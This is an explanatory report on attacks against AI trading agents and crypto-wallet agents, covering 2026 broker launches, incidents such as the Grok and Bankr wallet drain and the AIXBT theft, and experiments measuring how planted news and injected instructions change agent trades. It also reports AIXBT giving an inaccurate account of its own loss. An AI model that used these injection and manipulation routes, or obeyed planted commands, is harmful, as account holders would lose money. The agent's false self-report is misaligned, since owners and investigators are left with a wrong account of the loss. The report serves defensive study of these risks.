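# Compromised AI trading agents and financial fraud

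## AI trading agents and the accounts they control

An AI trading agent is a system that reads information, decides on trades and can place orders in an account. It is built on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Computer programs have traded for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules to numbers. An AI trading agent also reads prose, so its owner can state a strategy in ordinary English, and a press release or a forum post can change what it buys.

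That openness to text also exposes the agent to fraud, because anyone whose text it reads may be able to influence what it does with its owner's money. An agent is compromised when an outsider steers its decisions or outputs, either by breaking into the system or by feeding it manipulated content. The outsider may want it to buy a particular stock, send money away, or recommend a bad investment to the person who relies on it. Since May 2026, several large US brokers have let ordinary customers connect agents to real accounts.

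### How an agent makes a trade

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a study of attacks on trading agents, write the core of the process as a function. On each trading day the agent takes in a market snapshot m and a body of text x, and returns a decision:

π(m, x) = (α, q, tp, sl)

The snapshot holds the day's opening, high, low and closing prices, the volume traded, and technical indicators, which are statistics computed from past prices and volumes. The text comes from news, social media, company financial figures and sometimes analysts' commentary. In the output, α is buy, sell or hold, and q is a whole number of shares. The last two terms are prices for follow-up orders. A take-profit order sells once the price has risen to a set level, and a stop-loss order sells once the price has fallen to a set level. Building such an agent doesn't take much engineering. Wang and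 Saxena's test agent is 130 lines of Python around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model.

Most of the retail products receive data and send orders through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents call outside tools. A broker runs an MCP server that offers several tools. One might return the account's holdings, and another might accept an order. The model writes a request for a tool, the agent's software passes the request to the server, and the server returns the result as text for the model to read. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, an agent connected this way to the US broker Robinhood can read the account's value, buying power, positions, balances and order history, and can buy and sell stocks on its own.

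An ordinary hypothetical trade shows where the weak points are. A customer puts $2,000 into an account for the agent and tells it to buy $200 of a certain carmaker's stock on any morning when the price has dropped and nothing in the news explains the drop.

The agent starts by reading that instruction and treats it as coming from the customer, although the model receives only the text and cannot tell who typed it.

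The agent then calls a tool for prices, which returns $10 a share, down 4% since yesterday. The agent cannot observe the exchange directly, so it relies on the tool for the price. A second price feed would provide some check if it drew on a different source.

The agent next reads the news, which is the input it is least able to check. Its software collects a dozen headlines and posts about the carmaker and pastes them, or a summary of them, into the model's input. Wang and Saxena point out that such material is typically not filtered for accuracy. In an earlier survey of 15 academic trading schemes, they found none that both verified where a news item came from and cross-checked it against other outlets. The agent therefore relies on strangers to be truthful about who wrote each item and what it reports, and on the summariser, if there is one, to summarise it fairly. Using a language model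 adds another difficulty, because the customer's instruction, the price data and the strangers' posts all reach the model as one long stretch of text. Labels mark which part is which, and developers train models to follow the labels, but nothing guarantees that a model won't treat text in a post as a command.

Suppose nothing in the news explains the fall. The agent queries the broker's server for the account's cash balance, reads its notes from earlier sessions, and treats both as accurate. The model then outputs a decision to buy 20 shares, take profit at $11, and stop the loss at $9.50. The software turns this into an order and sends it.

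The broker can confirm that the customer authorised the connection and that the account holds $200, but it has to trust the agent's reason for trading because the order doesn't show whether the dip was real or forged. The order goes through, the server returns a confirmation, and the agent records that it bought 20 shares on an unexplained fall. When the agent reads this record the next day, it will treat it as fact.

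A human day trader relies on much the same feeds, but an agent may run with nobody watching. Another difference, which Wang and Saxena stress, is that thousands of agents may read one feed under nearly identical instructions, so a single false post could push many accounts into the same trade at once.

### Advice, brokerage accounts and crypto wallets

How much harm a compromised agent can do depends heavily on what it can reach. Some assistants only advise. When Robinhood opened its accounts to agents, OpenAI had recently given ChatGPT finance features that, as The Decoder described them, let users share financial data and ask for analysis but not trade or move money. An attacker who steers an assistant of this sort still has to get a person to act on the bad advice. (Strictly, a system that cannot place orders falls outside the definition of a trading agent. It belongs here because the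 same chatbot can become one as soon as its user connects it to a broker.)

An agent that trades through a broker can lose money on a trade nobody approved. But an attacker who manipulates the agent into making a trade does not receive the money directly. The account ends up with shares, perhaps overpriced ones, and the attacker profits only by holding a position in the same market. Brokers have an interest in stopping agents from moving money out of accounts. On 15 October 2026, Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokers, outlined a small MCP trial in which traders connect one AI model to its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), Schwab keeps control of authentication and bars the model from moving client funds.

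When an AI trading agent holds a crypto wallet, no bank or broker can refuse a payment or call it back. The agent, or software acting for it, controls the secret keys that authorise payments, and a transfer is final once the network confirms it. An attacker therefore needs only one transfer to an address they control, without a market position or a plan for selling anything.

### The retail launches of 2026

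On 27 May 2026, Robinhood announced a beta that let customers connect an agent of their choice over MCP to a separate account they funded for the purpose (Robinhood, 2026). The agent could trade only stocks, with options, crypto and futures to follow. Robinhood also announced a virtual credit card that an agent could use to shop. In its risk disclosures, the company stated that an agent might place orders without the customer's direct input on each one.

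Interactive Brokers, which serves more active investors, followed on 1 June with a more cautious design (Interactive Brokers, 2026). Clients could link Anthropic's Claude to their existing accounts, where it could read positions, open orders, trade history and market data. Claude could also draft trade instructions, but these waited in a separate tab until the client approved them. On 22 June the company added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, along with options and futures, and on 28 July it opened the connection to nearly any tool that supports MCP. Clients still had to turn each instruction into an order themselves.

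The promise lasted less than five months, until 21 October, when Interactive Brokers announced that eligible clients could authorise a connected AI to watch more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds and submit supported trades under criteria the client sets. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that the agent can now submit orders without approval for each trade.

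Wang and Saxena list Public.com, a smaller US broker, among the firms that followed Robinhood. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) lists Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull as companies that brought AI trading agents to retail customers in 2026. These products work rather differently. At Public, the customer approves each agent before it goes live, while users of SoFi's product, Composer, set the trading rules in advance and can test them on historical prices first.

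All of this still suited people comfortable with connecting software tools. On 29 September Robinhood announced agents built into its own app, which users set up by naming the agent, funding an account and picking a model. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but Robinhood itself said only that the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". In the demonstration Roberts watched, the available models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, all much newer than the GPT-4o-mini that Wang and Saxena took as the realistic retail configuration.

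Two features in the September announcement affect how outsiders might reach these agents. One, Loops, turns a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent carries out around the clock. The other is a shop that sells data feeds from 11 companies. One feed, which costs $8 a month, tracks emerging narratives in social media chatter across thousands of US stocks, giving public posts a direct route into what an agent reads.

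Robinhood said in September that over 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts reported the second number as agents "transacting", but tool use includes every price check and balance lookup. The average is about 200 uses per account per day, which is unremarkable for software that keeps polling for prices but hard to believe as a count of trades.

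The money involved is still modest. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Robinhood's third-quarter call on 27 October, reports chief executive Vlad Tenev saying that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that Robinhood customers held in total. Divided among September's 150,000 agentic accounts, it comes to about $1,700 each, and probably less if more customers had signed up by the time of the call. Tenev said use and trading were accelerating. For now, hijacking one account of average size would yield little. An attacker would want to control many at once, or use them to buy a thinly traded asset, meaning a stock or token with so few standing orders that modest purchases move its price.

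### Attacks, mistakes and shams

Two of the attacks on trading agents look alike from outside but work differently. In prompt injection, an agent follows an instruction contained in text it reads as data. In the carmaker example, one of the forum posts would contain a command aimed at the software, and the agent would follow it as though the customer had given it. Information injection supplies false evidence without changing the agent's instructions. Someone publishes an invented story about the carmaker, and the agent does what its owner asked but relies on the false story. Wang and Saxena argue that this makes false news harder to defend against by examining content alone, because an invented report of an executive's arrest looks like a real one and contains no suspicious command to filter out.

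Two older frauds, account takeover and pump-and-dump, are also relevant. Account takeover is the unauthorised use of a customer's account, usually with stolen login details. A thief with the password can place orders directly, without tricking the agent. Pump-and-dump means buying an asset cheaply, causing others to bid up its price, and then selling to them. The classic version relies on persuasion by phone calls, spam or forum posts. In a later variant that combines it with account takeover, the fraudster buys an obscure stock and then uses hijacked brokerage accounts to buy much more of it. A steered AI agent could take the place of either the persuaded investor or the hijacked account, because the fraudster persuades the agent to buy but the account's owner makes no decision.

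Agents also lose money with no attacker involved. On 22 February 2026, a crypto trading bot named Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 according to the bot. An OpenAI employee had built it, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", and it had been live for less than three days. Finder's report treats the loss as an error and mentions no hijacker, and the bot had no connection to a brokerage account. It would be wrong to count the case as an attack, though the payment would look much like a theft on the blockchain.

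The difference between a mistake and a theft matters when choosing defences. A cap on the size of each transfer would have limited the loss in either case, but a filter for hostile text would not have stopped a bot that got the amount wrong by itself.

Some schemes sell "AI trading" that barely exists. The promoter takes deposits and advertises returns from a clever algorithm, but may not run an agent at all. This is ordinary investment fraud, because the promoter deceives the customer directly and there is no software for an outsider to hijack. Such a scheme involves a compromised agent only when someone manipulates a real agent into recommending it to a person who trusts that agent.

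## How attackers take control of an agent that holds money

An attacker needs some form of access to hijack a real agent, and the easiest way to get it is through a public post that the agent happens to read. Other attackers gain access to the agent's tools, its memory, its operator's control panel, or the passwords and keys to the account. In the most extreme case, the victim installs the attacker's own software, believing it is a trading agent.

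Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed the security of agents that spend and trade, drawing on roughly 140 papers, protocol documents and industry reports. (An SoK, or systematization of knowledge, organises existing research and usually reports no new experiments.) They divided an agent system into layers, such as the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of its keys and the settlement of payments. For each ordered pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who compromised the first could do harm at the second while bypassing that layer's own defences.

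The exercise produced 12 attack paths, and Mao and colleagues consider four of them the most immediate risks: injected text that triggers a payment, a tool that feeds the agent false data, a tool that alters an order after the agent has decided correctly, and a tampered software component. They say all four have "direct support", but that label covers laboratory demonstrations as well as real incidents. They call two other paths speculative, one that starts with a backdoor planted in the model during training and one that exploits gaps in regulation.

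Their scheme covers only agents that act without a person approving each transaction. It would exclude the Interactive Brokers connection of June 2026, where clients had to approve every order, but include the October version.

### Public text

An attacker who can only publish text controls a few sentences of what the agent reads. The owner's instructions, the model, the tools, the keys and the account limits stay unchanged. The attacker usually doesn't know when the agent will read the text, what else it will read with it, or what strategy the owner has set.

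News articles and social media posts are the obvious places for attackers to plant instructions. Mao and colleagues add token names, contract descriptions and transaction notes, which are specific to crypto. Anyone can create a token and choose its name, so an agent that looks through new tokens for something to buy is reading text written by strangers, even if its owner never connected it to a news feed.

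Prompt injection through any of these can have two results. In what Mao and colleagues call prompt-to-transaction, the agent makes a payment or trade that its owner never asked for. In prompt-to-key, the agent reveals or misuses the wallet's secret key. If the key leaks, the attacker no longer needs the agent. The evidence for this second path is thin, with only one work listed as direct support.

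Information injection needs the same access and leaves the agent obeying its owner. Experiments with false news have changed agents' trades in this way.

### A message to the agent

Some agents also reply to posts, take direct messages or negotiate with other agents. An attacker who can write to an agent directly can choose when to do so, see the response and try again with different wording, which someone who plants a news story mostly cannot do. The attacker still cannot access the keys or change the account limits.

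In February 2026, the bot Lobstar Wilde gave away its holdings by mistake after a stranger's message reached software that could empty its wallet. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, well above the bot's own figure, and attributes the transfer to a misread request for a small donation. A few months later, an attacker deliberately exploited a similar weakness.

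### The Grok and Bankr transfer

On 4 May 2026, an agent called Bankr moved 3 billion DRB tokens out of a crypto wallet belonging to Grok, the xAI chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Bankr is separate from Grok, which could not move the money itself. Bankr takes plain-English commands to buy, sell, swap and send tokens, and its users can give those commands in public replies on X.

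Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's team said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet either.

This arrangement is reasonable for a human user, who has presumably decided to spend the money before typing the command. But Grok's account publishes whatever the model writes in response to strangers, so anyone who could talk to Grok had some influence over what the wallet's "owner" said.

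Bankr's developers had seen the danger more than a year earlier. In March 2025, they stopped Bankr from responding to Grok after users had prompted Grok into launching tokens, including DRB, through Bankr (ForkLog, *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*). Fees from those tokens had put more than half a million dollars into Grok's wallet, according to Coinglass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, said at the time that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

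According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, 0xDeployer said an earlier version of the agent had a hard-coded rule to ignore Grok's replies, to stop one language model from passing injected commands to another. The developers failed to carry the rule over when they rewrote the agent.

The wallet's permissions had also widened. Bankr sells club memberships as blockchain tokens, and a wallet that holds one gets greater powers to transfer funds. BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* report that the attacker sent a membership token to Grok's wallet as a gift. CryptoSlate reports only that the attacker had identified one in the wallet beforehand. The gift version is more worrying because a wallet's owner normally doesn't have to accept an incoming token, so an outsider could have raised the wallet's permissions without the owner doing anything.

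The attacker then got Grok to publish a reply containing a payment instruction addressed to Bankr. Because the reply came from the account tied to the wallet, Bankr treated it as the owner's order, signed the transfer and broadcast it. Grok had written text for a user, as it normally does, and Bankr had executed a command from the right account. The error lay in the link between them, because a reply from Grok's account showed only that Grok had written the words, not that the wallet's owner wanted to pay.

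The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* attributes the loss to how the AI interpreted its input, not to a flaw in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). Nobody stole the wallet's keys, and an audit of the contract code would not have found the problem.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them. 0xDeployer later said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20%. Some reports described the part the attacker kept as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security hole.

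The DRB Task Force, which spoke up for the token's community, rejected that friendly description and called the case outright theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. In both accounts, the victims had no way to reverse the transfer and got most of the value back because the attacker cooperated.

Bankr has since put a stricter block on Grok's account. It also pointed other users to a switch that stops the agent from acting on replies on X.

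Bankr suffered another breach that month. According to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*, the company confirmed that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse the affected users in full, but was still investigating. The attacker could have stolen keys, broken into the company's systems or steered another agent, and the confirmation alone doesn't establish which.

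### Third-party tools

An attacker who controls a tool can tamper with the information the agent uses to make a decision or with the order that follows. In the carmaker trade, a corrupted price tool might report a 4% fall that never happened, and the agent would buy for a reason that looked sound but was false. Alternatively, the price might be right and the agent might correctly decide to buy 20 shares, but the tool that sends the order could change the quantity, the stock or the destination of the money. An owner who later read the agent's reasoning would find nothing wrong with it. The attacker does not have to alter the model or the owner's instructions in either case.

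Mao and colleagues distinguish both from a slower attack on price sources, in which the attacker shifts a feed by small amounts over a long period. No single trade looks odd, but the agent's holdings drift towards a bad position. They also warn that an attack can begin before the agent calls any tool. Agents choose tools partly by their descriptions, so a misleading description can lead an agent to choose a malicious tool.

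Add-ons and code packages can do more damage than a false price feed because they may run on the same machine as the agent and read its keys directly. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) describes how a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, got into the software of an autonomous crypto trading agent and gave hackers access to users' wallets. The entry links the malware to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group, and lists Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, as co-author of the code change that added the package. The OECD's monitor uses AI to generate these summaries from news coverage, so some details may be unreliable.

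If the entry is right, the hackers gained access through a bad component that the trading agent's developers had accepted with a coding assistant's help, not through any bad decision by the agent.

Attackers can also steal wallet credentials through ordinary crypto software. Ars Technica's *Malicious packages for dYdX cryptocurrency exchange empties user wallets* (2026) describes tampered packages that stole them from developers and back-end systems using the dYdX exchange. The case did not involve an AI agent, but an agent could have lost its keys in the same way if its developer had installed one of those packages.

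Agents also use add-ons. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents that can hold their own crypto wallets, lets users install "skills" that give an agent new abilities. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several skills that carried malware, including two that steal data from Macs.

### Stored memory

Memory poisoning means planting false entries in the records that an agent keeps between sessions and later treats as fact.

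Mao and colleagues describe three forms of attack. In the first, the attacker gets false material into a channel that the agent records, such as messages from other agents or the output of a tool. In the second, the attacker words an entry so that the agent's search system retrieves it ahead of genuine ones. In the third, the attacker forges nothing and instead exploits entries that were once true, such as a spending policy that the owner has since changed.

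An attacker may need little access to plant false memories in an agent. If the agent saves the notes attached to blockchain transactions, anyone who sends a transaction can write to its memory, so the attack may be as easy as writing a public post. Unlike an injected instruction, which works only while the text is in the model's context, a false memory can come back in later sessions, and the agent's behaviour may change so gradually that the owner doesn't notice.

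The attack doesn't change the model, the standing instructions or the keys, so a new password or a restart won't remove the problem. Researchers have demonstrated the attack on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents.

### The operator's control panel

Many operators run an agent through a web dashboard where they can set its instructions, watch its activity and queue tasks. An intruder who gets into the dashboard has the operator's authority and doesn't need to trick the model, because the agent is supposed to follow instructions sent from there. Limits that a broker or wallet enforces separately still apply, unless the intruder can change them from the dashboard too.

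Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* reported that researchers had found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that operators had left on the public internet with no login. A fault in shared infrastructure can also affect many agents at once. Mao and colleagues mention a vulnerability in Virtuals Protocol, a platform for creating crypto agents, that could have affected every agent launched the same way.

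The best-known theft that may have used this route involved AIXBT, a Virtuals agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. At about 2:00 UTC on 18 March 2025, it sent 55.5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from its wallet to an attacker. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* values the loss at about $106,200.

Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the developer, who posts as 0rxbt, said a hacker had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payments. By this account, the hacker did not need to trick the agent.

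AIXBT gave a different account in its own posts, writing that it had been "baited" into sending the ether and calling this a lesson about automating large transactions. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) partly supported this account, reporting that the attacker seemed to have coaxed AIXBT with a series of social media posts and had also gained unauthorised control of part of its operations.

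The agent's posts are weak evidence of what happened. A language model has no special knowledge of what caused its own losses, and AIXBT also wrongly gave the total as 30 ether. After the developer's statement, it dropped the baiting story and promised better security after a server migration. The developer was far better placed to know the cause, but also had a product to protect. AIXBT's token fell more than 21% that day, and an agent that strangers can talk out of its money looks worse to customers than one with a hacked dashboard.

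The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved the keys, which is consistent with a break-in. But The Block noted that nobody had published a detailed technical breakdown, and the AI Incident Database entry, which gives the dashboard explanation, is based on a single news report. The dashboard explanation is more likely, but this judgment relies mostly on the developer's account.

The two accounts are also closer than they first appear. The intruder reportedly queued prompts, and the agent then acted on them, so an outsider steered AIXBT's behaviour in either version. They differ on whether those prompts arrived with the operator's authority or as posts from strangers. A stronger login would have helped only in the first case. (The agent said its "simu wallet" was the one affected. The Block took this to mean a simulation wallet used for building model portfolios, while the AI Incident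 Database lists a trading platform called Simulacrum. The ether was real in either case.)

### Stolen credentials

A thief who has the account's credentials can empty the account without tampering with the agent's instructions, tools or memory. The agent may keep trading normally during the theft.

How much a thief can do depends on which credential they steal. The private key to a crypto wallet gives a thief full control of its funds. Charles Schwab's trial connection bars the AI model from moving client funds, so someone who stole only the access to that connection could presumably place trades but not withdraw money.

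Step Finance, a crypto portfolio platform, lost its treasury through stolen access on 31 January 2026. The company put the loss at about $40 million and blamed compromised devices belonging to its executives, according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026). Step Finance recovered about $4.7 million. Halborn, a blockchain security company, puts the loss at approximately $30 million and also describes an attack on private keys and signing infrastructure. The company's explanation does not involve an AI agent, although at least one list of AI agent failures includes the theft.

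### Counterfeit agents

The last route works even if the victim has no agent, because the attacker offers a fake one. *Malicious trading website drops malware that hands your browser to attackers* (Malwarebytes, April 2026) exposed a website for "TradingClaw", supposedly an AI assistant for TradingView, a market analysis platform. The site had no connection with TradingView or with a legitimate startup that has nearly the same name. Its download installed Needle Stealer, malware that takes screenshots and copies browser data, login sessions and wallet files. The site showed search engines a harmless page at the same address.

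*Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September on a campaign that HP's researchers caught between April and June. The campaign's malware, Needle, looks for seven wallet extensions in the victim's browser, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom, and replaces them with copies. The copy asks for the password as usual, so a familiar unlock screen doesn't prove that the wallet is genuine. The copy then sends the password to the attacker, who can spend the funds.

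In this case the attacker controls the victim's browser and wallet but does not touch the blockchain or the real wallet companies' systems. If the victim already ran a genuine agent on the same computer, the attacker could also steal its login sessions and use them to hijack it. Malwarebytes did not report the number of victims or the amount lost.

### Thefts by transfer, not by trade

In the Bankr and AIXBT cases, the attackers had the tokens sent straight to themselves rather than making an agent buy an overpriced asset and profiting from the other side of the trade. Needle Stealer also aims to control the victim's funds directly. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case of an outsider steering an AI trading agent's trades for profit.

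A much-repeated story about a $45 million breach appears in *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever* (Noda, 2026), which claims that attackers fed false prices to AI trading agents, whose trades then drained several crypto exchanges. But Noda names no victim, agent or transaction, and a blockchain theft of that size should leave publicly visible transactions. The article also blames AI agents for the Step Finance loss, which the company traced to its executives' devices. Halborn reports an earlier $45 million figure, which the investigator ZachXBT gave for thefts from Coinbase users in the first week of May 2025. Those thefts relied on deceiving the users themselves. It is unclear whether Noda's number comes from that count. Without better evidence that agents were involved, the story doesn't belong among the recorded incidents.

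The lack of confirmed cases offers limited reassurance. Agent trading at large US brokers is only months old, and crypto wallets were an easier target for thieves. A trade manipulated by an attacker would also be much harder to spot than a stolen wallet balance. Anyone could see 3 billion tokens leave Grok's wallet for a stranger's address, but if a fake story led an agent to buy the wrong stock, the account history would show what looked like an ordinary losing trade, with a plausible reason beside it.

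## How false news changes an agent's trades

There is no confirmed case of an outsider steering an agent's trades for profit, so the evidence that false news can do this comes from experiments. Researchers typically run an agent on real market data from a past day, run it again with an invented news item added, and compare the two decisions. In October 2026, Wang and Saxena reported that their agent ignored most planted instructions but changed its trades after most planted facts.

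### Why an agent that ignores orders still acts on facts

An agent that trades a carmaker's shares has a reason to ignore a forum post telling it to sell everything, because doing so would conflict with its owner's strategy. But if a post falsely reports that the carmaker has recalled every vehicle it sold this year, the agent can sell in response and still be trading on the news, as its owner asked.

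The model can't tell from its training data whether the news is true, because its training ended before the news broke. Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed single news passages to four recent models in *One Fabrication Is Enough* and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones, so an agent that dropped every passage it flagged would lose nearly half its real news.

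Models also seldom question on their own whether a news article is true. When Zhang and Stadie put a false article among five passages and asked a model to weigh the evidence and make a forecast, it gave the invented event as its reason in 95% of cases and expressed doubt about the event in 6%.

An owner could tell the agent to wait for confirmation of every report. The agent would then also be slower to act on true first reports, and would lose some of the speed that makes a news-reading agent attractive.

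### What Wang and Saxena tested

Wang and Saxena's attacker could only post text in public, without knowing the agent's model or instructions and without a broker account.

Wang and Saxena targeted their small GPT-4o-mini agent, which follows price trends and holds one position at a time. The agent receives market data, news, a summary of its holdings, its buying power and a setting for how boldly to trade. They ran it in a simulator using historical data for 15 US stocks, including Apple, Tesla and Exxon Mobil. They posted nothing publicly and placed no real orders.

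With unmodified news, the agent chose to hold ten stocks and buy five, and these decisions were the baseline. A language model can answer the same question differently on different tries, so a changed decision might be due to chance. To test for this, the agent ran ten more times on each stock's unmodified news, with the same slight randomness as in the attacks. Its decision changed in none of the 150 runs. This null control makes it unlikely that chance variation produced the main results.

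The main test tried 25 pieces of false information and 20 planted instructions ten times each on every stock, for 3,750 runs with false information and 3,000 with instructions. A second test added 990 runs with 22 kinds of invented event, and smaller tests of wording, settings and models brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

Their measure, the attack success rate (ASR), is the share of runs in which the decision differs from the baseline:

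ASR = (1/R) × Σ 1[π_r(m, x ⊕ A) ≠ π₀(m, x)]

As before, m is the market snapshot and x is the text the agent reads. A is the false item, and ⊕ means adding it to that text. R is the number of runs, π₀ is the baseline decision, and π_r is the decision in run r. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they match, and Σ adds these values over all runs. Two decisions count as different if the action or the number of shares changes, but not if only the take-profit or stop-loss price does.

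In an invented example, the carmaker agent would normally buy 20 shares. Someone adds the false recall report and runs the agent five times. It holds three times, buys only 5 shares once, and once buys 20 shares with a lower stop-loss price. The first four decisions differ from the baseline and the last one doesn't, so the success rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/5 = 80%, even though an attacker who wanted the agent to sell would have failed in all five runs.

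### False information against planted instructions

| What the attacker planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| **False information, all kinds** | **61.7%** |
| One concrete invented event | 79.1% |
| A panel of false technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| A selective set of indicators | 52.5% |
| A claim about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| **Planted instructions, all kinds** | **13.8%** |
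| A claim to hold authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| New or altered instructions | 16.9% |
| An attempt to lift the agent's trading rules | 8.9% |
| An attempt to misuse its tools | 6.7% |

Some of these categories complicate the comparison. The agent had no tools, so instructions to misuse tools could not work as intended. Wang and Saxena calculate that leaving those instructions out raises the lower average to 16.2%. The items with selective indicators also told the agent to decide on those indicators alone, which makes them partly instructions. Without them, false information averages about 64%. Neither correction changes the gap between the two averages much.

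It is easier to read too much into the 14% figure. It comes from testing a fixed set of fairly familiar instructions on one agent with a firm trading policy. Even in that test, the rate ranged from 0% for Apple to more than half for Amazon and Nebius, an AI computing company. In May, Bankr obeyed a planted payment command and sent away Grok's tokens because its designers had built it to take commands from posts.

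False reports of concrete events were the most effective. Two such reports, both about senior executives, changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every run. Ten nearly identical runs on one stock provide little more information than one run, so Wang and Saxena count each stock once. This gives 15 successes out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval from 78% to 100%.

In the second test, invented regulatory news changed an average of 67% of decisions, news about executives, insiders and short sellers changed 64%, and vague talk about a company's prospects changed 26%. The effect of individual stories varied widely. A rumour about export controls changed 87% of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, changed only 29%.

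A false report of strong earnings also changed more decisions (71%) than a false report of weak earnings (22%). Most of the agents owned no shares and planned to do nothing. Good news could make them buy, but bad news often confirmed that they should stay out, which counts as a failure under the formula.

The formula counts any changed decision as a success, whether or not the change went the attacker's way. Wang and Saxena checked the direction of the changes for the 22 invented events. The decision changed in 543 of 990 runs, and in 474 of those the agent made exactly the trade the false news pointed to. In another 60, bad news led the agent to cancel a planned purchase but not to sell. In the other nine, the decision moved in the opposite direction. Counting only exact matches lowers the success rate in this test from 55% to 48%, so the loose definition accounts for only a small part of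 the result.

### Source and urgency

The agent also reacted to how a report was written. When Wang and Saxena removed either the source or the signs of urgency from a false report of an executive's arrest, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, even though the claim stayed the same. Describing a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference. Genuine breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so an agent can't ignore all reports that do.

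This finding is based on very little data. Each wording test used one stock and five runs, and the runs had so little randomness that five matching answers are closer to one observation than to five.

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that the claimed publisher of a false article made almost no difference to its effect. They tested forecasting systems, which read news and estimate the probability of an event, built on small open models. Whether the same false articles were attributed to major news agencies, obscure websites or frequently appearing outlets, the forecast moved by 21 to 22 percentage points. Wang and Saxena suggest that trading agents, unlike forecasting systems, take attribution into account. But the experiments also differed, because Lu and Zhang replaced one publisher with another, while Wang and Saxena removed the source. A model might give more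 weight to a report that names a source, regardless of which source it is.

Omitting the source of a headline doesn't seem to make newer models much more cautious either. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a September survey of 15 trading schemes, includes an experiment on three models released in 2026. Each model managed 300 shares in a company and received one unsourced headline that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 100%. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. For the two models that Wang and Saxena retested, it made little difference to use a different kind of bad news or a longer prompt with a risk manager's advice.

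### What the agent was already going to do

In the October experiments, the success rate of false information varied more by stock than by the kind of information. The average ranged from 34% on Microsoft to 87% on Amazon. The agent's original plans explain part of this variation. It changed 68% of its decisions on the ten stocks it would otherwise not have traded, and 48% on the five it would have bought.

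False indicator panels changed 91% of hold decisions but only 12% of buy decisions, the largest gap between the two. Wang and Saxena argue that a false panel can prompt a trade where none was planned but can't overturn a purchase that the real indicators support. A simpler explanation is that the panels, which they describe as written to suggest a rising price, gave an agent that was about to buy no reason to change its mind. By contrast, an invented event reversed every planned purchase.

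False news changed none of the decisions made by agents that already owned the stock, compared with 58% for agents that owned none. But the reference agent had already decided to sell those shares on the unmodified news, so a false report that also encouraged selling changed nothing. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that this result doesn't show resistance to false news. Their September experiment is more informative because GPT-5.6 Luna never traded its 300 shares without a headline but sold them in most cases with one.

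A cautious setting helped mainly when the agent already planned to hold. Across five stocks, false news changed 70% of decisions in aggressive mode, 55% in medium mode and 28% in conservative mode. In conservative mode, false news changed no decisions on Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, where the agent planned to hold, but 70% on Amazon and Tesla, where it planned to buy. On Tesla, the conservative agent did worse than the aggressive one, whose decisions changed only 50% of the time.

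### Larger and newer models

Most of Wang and Saxena's 10,000 decisions come from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They also ran five of their strongest attacks on larger OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each. The rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5.

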